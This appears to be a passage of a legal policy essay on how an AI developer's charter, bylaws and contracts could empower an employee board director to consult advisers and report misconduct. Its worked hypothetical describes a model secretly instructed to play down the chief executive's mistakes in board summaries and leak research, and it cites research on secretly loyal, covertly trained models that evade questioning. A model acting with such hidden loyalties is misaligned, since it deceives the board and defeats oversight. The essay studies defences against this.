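In 2023, Ilya Sutskever had no agreed adviser to check his memo about Sam Altman and no outside body to send it to. An AI developer could decide on both an adviser and an outside body before its first employee director takes office. Delaware law gives the company more freedom to do this than German law, which does not let a company's articles loosen the duty of secrecy.

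### What a charter can change

The terms of an employee seat can go in a statute, the company's charter, its bylaws, or a contract with the director. A statute binds everyone, including prosecutors, but a legislature must pass it. The charter is the founding document a company files with the state, and changing it takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Bylaws are internal rules that shareholders can change, as can the board if the charter allows it. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but the company cannot change it without the director's agreement.

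The seat belongs in the charter. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect a director. An existing company can create such a class by amending its charter. It could then issue a single share to a staff trust, whose five trustees would have to vote as employees direct by secret ballot. Delaware judges let directors share confidential information with a shareholder that elects them, so the trust would also give the director a few colleagues to consult. However, the existing shareholders must approve the amendment, so founders who control the votes can block a seat meant to check them.

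A company could instead give staff an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that one of its directors, Paul Christiano, will be an observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. An observer's duties come mainly from a contract, so the company can let an observer speak more freely than a director. But an observer has no statutory right to documents and can be asked to leave by the board, so a full seat is better for someone who may have to prove misconduct.

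A charter can change a board's powers considerably. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel* discusses a 2004 case in which a Delaware judge upheld a charter term that took away the board's power to set a date for a shareholder vote. But a charter cannot waive damages for disloyalty, so a clause freeing the employee director from liability for leaks would not cover disloyal leaks, which are the cases that matter most.

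The drafter should instead have the company consent in advance to particular disclosures. If the company has agreed that the trustees may see a paper, a director who shows it to them does not breach the company's confidence. A director who used the permission to help a competitor would still be disloyal. Delaware courts do not seem to have ruled on such a clause, so a narrow clause is safer than a broad one.

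The drafter must also stop a later majority from deleting the seat's terms. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders amend a charter in a way that cut short sitting directors' terms of office. A class of shares gets its own vote on amendments that harm its special rights, but the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) held that the ability to sue for carelessness was not a special right of Fox Corporation's Class A shares. On that narrow reading, the staff share's right to elect a director is safe, but the director's right to consult an adviser may not be. The charter should therefore require the staff trust's consent to any change in the seat's terms, whether by amendment or by merger.

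Contracts were once an unreliable way to bind a board to act in a certain way. In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, Judge Laster ruled that the statute, which gives the board the power to direct the company, prevails over the market practice of limiting boards by shareholder agreement. Delaware's legislature changed the law that year to allow more of these agreements, but they still cannot include terms that a charter could not.

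### Which information, and for whom

The terms should name the recipients as well as the subjects. One possible division is:

| Recipient | What the director may share | What the director must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trust | Papers on jobs, safety and staff concerns | Deal terms, personnel files, model weights |
| Cleared adviser | Anything the director may see | Material that the law bars the adviser from seeing |
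| Outside authority | Evidence of a matter on an agreed list | Anything the authority does not need to understand it |
| All employees | The director's own votes and what the board has released | Other confidential matters |

A list like this spares the director from having to judge alone, with a career at stake, what is in the company's interest. But no drafter can foresee every case, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Five trustees are manageable, but half of the works council members in Franca and Doherty's Slovenian study doubted that their colleagues could handle confidential information properly, and all the interviewees wanted more training for employee representatives.

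German law already extends the duty of secrecy to public officials who receive a director's reports, and this is a good model for the trustees. They should sign confidentiality agreements and, if the company is listed, not trade its shares while they hold inside information. The charter should contain the director's right to share information with them. The bylaws can cover details such as how managers mark secret pages and when the marking expires.

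### An adviser the director can always call

An adviser could have told Sutskever which claims in his memo needed a second source. The adviser should be a lawyer who can bring in a technical expert. Both should pass security checks in advance so that the director does not have to wait weeks for them when something goes wrong.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, but only if the expert was selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". A friend whom the director hires privately as an adviser may not qualify. The company could instead appoint an adviser from the staff trust's shortlist, for a fixed term during which managers could not dismiss them.

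Companies will object that giving employee directors their own adviser creates a second legal department that works against the first. The adviser would cost money, but not much for a frontier developer, and a good one will also talk directors out of making weak accusations. The charter should guarantee the right to an adviser, and a contract should set the adviser's fees and duties.

### Outside recipients

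Naming an outside recipient in advance lets the company check that the recipient can keep secrets and understand the evidence. One candidate is the US government's AI centre (called both CAISI and CAISSI in recent writing). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the centre write a standard for what developers must report about handing research, review and decisions over to AI agents. The centre would have the technical knowledge to understand a director's report, but it may not have the power to order a company to act.

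Outside auditors are another possibility. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor would already know the company's systems, but the company hires the auditor, so the contract should guarantee the employee director direct access to the auditor. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

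Naming only one government recipient is risky if the chief executive has powerful friends in that government. The drafter should add a second one that answers to someone else, such as a state attorney general. Because offices also change their names and powers, the charter could cover any authority that a future AI law designates. The Delaware Code allows this by letting most charter terms depend on outside facts, including another body's decision, if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the terms.

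The company's permission to report belongs in the charter, but only a statute can require an authority to accept reports, give it power to act on them, or protect the director from prosecution.

### A duty to report

A permission leaves the director to decide whether to use it, and colleagues can press them not to. A duty removes that choice. A director who must report certain matters can tell an angry chief executive that staying silent would have been a breach. The drawback is that directors may report trivial matters to protect themselves, so the list should be short. It might contain:

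- hidden instructions or training that make a model serve a particular person or group
- false statements to the board or a regulator about safety tests
- a decision to weaken human oversight of internal AI agents without the board's approval
- the theft of model weights

The director would report first to the board, excluding anyone under suspicion, and then to the outside authority if the board did not deal with the matter within 14 days. If waiting would risk serious harm, the director could go to the authority at once. The third item may become more important as AI agents take on more decisions. Pistillo and colleagues say people still make the major decisions about training and releasing models, but expect developers to start handing some of these to agents.

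Companies that act voluntarily should put the duty in their charters, and a statute should impose it on the rest. The statute could also require managers to report the same matters to the board, which is fairer than making one employee responsible for finding them.

### The director's job, pay and shares

An employee director at an AI developer may have far more to lose than a salary. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper also describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed this January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused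 her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and such cases are hard for the employee to prove.

A contract can therefore put the burden of proof on the company. It could forbid dismissal during the director's term and for a year afterwards unless a court finds serious cause. Until the court decides, the director would continue to receive pay and vest shares. The contract should also rule out non-disparagement agreements and secret arbitration.

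Some colleagues will resent a director whom the company can hardly dismiss, and a poor employee might run for the seat to save their job. Requiring two years' service before election would reduce that risk. The protection against dismissal should also cover ordinary changes in pay and duties, because a chief executive can punish a director without dismissing them.

A statute would reach companies that refuse to sign such a contract. Congress should add directors to the people the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover. The bill's test of a "substantial and specific" danger comes from older federal law, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The contract is still worth having, because legislators can narrow a protection at the last minute, as they did with California's SB 53, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of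 Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

### Legal costs

A director who is sued over their board work may run out of money before winning the case. Delaware companies must reimburse directors who successfully defend such a case, but only afterwards. The most useful term is therefore advancement, under which the company pays the director's lawyers as the case proceeds. Delaware law allows advancement but doesn't require it, so the bylaws should require it. Advancement can apply even when the company is suing the director, and the Court of Chancery can enforce it quickly.

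The director must promise to repay the legal fees if a court later decides that they were not entitled to the money. Shareholders may still object to paying both sides' lawyers, and they may never recover the money from a director who sold secrets and spent the proceeds. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because otherwise the richer side could win by continuing to sue.

Final reimbursement, called indemnity, has tighter limits. The director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a suit by the company, indemnity covers legal expenses but not damages. If the director loses such a suit, it covers nothing unless the court considers payment fair. The other directors normally decide whether a sitting director met the standard, so the contract should require them to leave that decision to an independent lawyer.

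Insurance may cover what the company cannot, but many policies exclude claims by a company against its own directors. The drafter should ask the insurer to remove that exclusion. The contract should also cover cases the director brings, such as over dismissal, because statutory advancement covers only the costs of defending a case.

Bylaws protect the director's right to these payments better than they protect the director's other rights, because once the disputed act has happened, the company cannot reduce a right to payment in its charter or bylaws unless the original text expressly allowed it.

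### Removing the director

Only the staff trust could remove the director without cause, so the drafter has to decide how easily employees can force a removal. Staff as angry as OpenAI's were in November 2023 might want their director out within days. Requiring a two-thirds vote and a 60-day wait would give the director time to explain, though until then staff would be represented by someone they no longer trusted. These rules can go in the trust's deed, and the charter can protect them from change.

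Shareholders as a whole can remove the director for cause, so the charter should state that a disclosure the terms allow is not cause. It should also require the director to be an employee when elected, but not afterwards. If the director had to remain an employee, the chief executive could end the board term by firing them. A director who joins a competitor should lose the seat.

If the seat becomes vacant, the text that Counsel Stack publishes lets the remaining directors elected by the same class fill it, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. If there is only one employee director, no one would be left to fill the seat, so the charter should require a new staff ballot within 30 days.

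### Secrets the company cannot release

The company can consent to the disclosure of its own trade secrets, but not those of a chip supplier or customer. The adviser should remove other firms' secrets from a report unless the law permits disclosing them.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, need a stricter rule because anyone who copies them can run the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes between keeping weights secret and protecting a model's integrity, which means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. A director who reports a hidden change is protecting the model's integrity and rarely needs to endanger the secrecy of its weights, so the terms can forbid the director to take weights out of the company. If experts must examine the weights for a hidden loyalty, they can do so on the company's own secure computers.

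Export controls are harder to plan for. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even in San Francisco. AI developers recruit worldwide, so this rule could apply to a trustee, the adviser or even the director. The company cannot waive the rules, and they change too often for a charter to list what they cover. A specialist lawyer should check technical material before the director shares it. A plain account of what someone told a model to do is much less likely to be controlled than the model's training code.

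Access is strictest for classified material. The government decides who may see it, and a clearance is not enough without a need to know. A board can formally exclude a director without a clearance from access, so an employee director at a developer that works for the armed forces might never see the most worrying papers. The charter can require the company to seek clearances for the director and the adviser, but the government may refuse. Reports containing classified material should go only to an authorised recipient, such as a cleared official in the inspector general's office of the department concerned.

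### The chief executive's private instructions

Suppose an appendix to a security report for the board lists changes to the instructions for the company's strongest AI model, which only staff can use. The board had not known about two of them. One, added on the chief executive's orders, tells the model to play down the chief executive's mistakes when it writes summaries for the board. The other tells it to send promising research results to the chief executive's private investment fund.

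*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper names an AI company executive as a possible beneficiary and mentions a publicly deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could use advanced AI to build loyalties into AI systems that others cannot detect.

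The director's first job is to secure the evidence. Asking the company's own model to analyse the appendix would be a mistake, because the model might be under instructions to alert the chief executive. Questioning the model for signs of suspicious behaviour may not reveal much. The secret-loyalties paper reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have loyalties that such questioning misses. Here the loyalty comes from written instructions, so a tamper-proof record of who changed them and when would be much better evidence. The lack of an earlier alarm proves little, because Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside these companies.

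Under German rules, the director can tell the other supervisory board members without alerting the managers, have a meeting called, and seek a majority vote to hire an expert. The supervisory board cannot rewrite the instructions itself, but it can press the other managers to do so, require its consent for future changes, or dismiss the chief executive.

Sending research to a private fund is probably a crime, so the director can report it to the Federal Office of Justice. Slanting the summaries may be only a breach of duty to the board, which the whistleblower act usually does not cover. The EU's AI Act may not help either, since its duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that developers put on the market. If the appendix revealed only the slanted summaries and the board did nothing, the director could challenge an unlawful board decision in court. Disclosing the summaries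 outside the company would mean relying on the uncertain human rights test.

Under present American rules, a director of a Delaware company can demand the full history of the instructions without a vote. A majority of the board can order the instructions removed the same day, because an American board has authority over management. Delaware law protects a transaction in which an officer has a personal interest if disinterested directors or shareholders approve it knowing the facts, or if it is fair to the company. The arrangement with the fund would be hard to defend, because nobody approved it and giving away research for nothing is hardly fair to the company.

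If the company is listed and misled investors about the fund, the director can go to the SEC. The slanted summaries alone would probably not break securities law, and SB 53 would help only if the case were catastrophic and the director's job involved safety. Once the board refused to act, the director would have no clearly protected way to report the summaries outside the company. A chief executive who controlled the votes could also replace the directors who had voted for an inquiry.

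Under the drafted terms, the director calls the adviser, who copies the instruction history. The director must then tell every board member except the chief executive, because hidden instructions are on the reporting list even if they are legal. The outside auditor tests the model on the company's computers, and the weights stay there. If the board has not both removed the instructions and informed the outside authority within 14 days, the director sends the authority the text of the instructions, the dates and the names of the people who approved them. The staff trust learns that the director has made a report and what kind of matter it concerns.

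Under the terms, the director could not go to a newspaper, and the authority might have no power to make the company do anything. The chief executive could still replace the other directors, but the employee director would keep the seat and the right to see documents. The main improvement over present law is that the director could report the slanted summaries outside the company without first showing that they were illegal.

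### Would executives stop telling the board?

A chief executive who knows that a board paper can reach a government office within two weeks will try to leave out the appendix. Honest managers might also put less in writing. A head of safety with a half-formed worry about a model might only mention it in conversation, and the board would learn of it later or not at all. This is the best argument against wide disclosure rights, and the evidence on leaks does not rule it out.

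Narrow terms reduce the risk that managers will withhold information from the board. Managers could still bring it merger plans, budgets and early product ideas without fear that the employee director would send them to an authority, because none of these is on the reporting list. Managers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to leaks. Most of the employee representatives in Franca and Doherty's interviews said that their companies were more open when business was good. Preventing the employee director from reporting concerns would not make managers more open when business is bad.

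A better reply is to give the board information that executives haven't selected. The bylaws could require the security team to send every director an automatic record of changes to the instructions of the company's strongest models, including changes ordered by the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs as a defence against sabotage, and the same logs would make it harder to hide private instructions. Directors need access to the original entries, because an AI-written summary could leave out what the chief executive wanted hidden.

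Executives could still make agreements in conversation that no log would record, but a private instruction to a model is easier to trace because it has to reach the model. For this kind of misconduct, automatic records and a short reporting list would probably give the board more information than it would lose through executives' caution. The balance is less certain for vague worries about safety, so the terms should not require reporting of early drafts and tentative opinions unless they contain evidence of something on the list.
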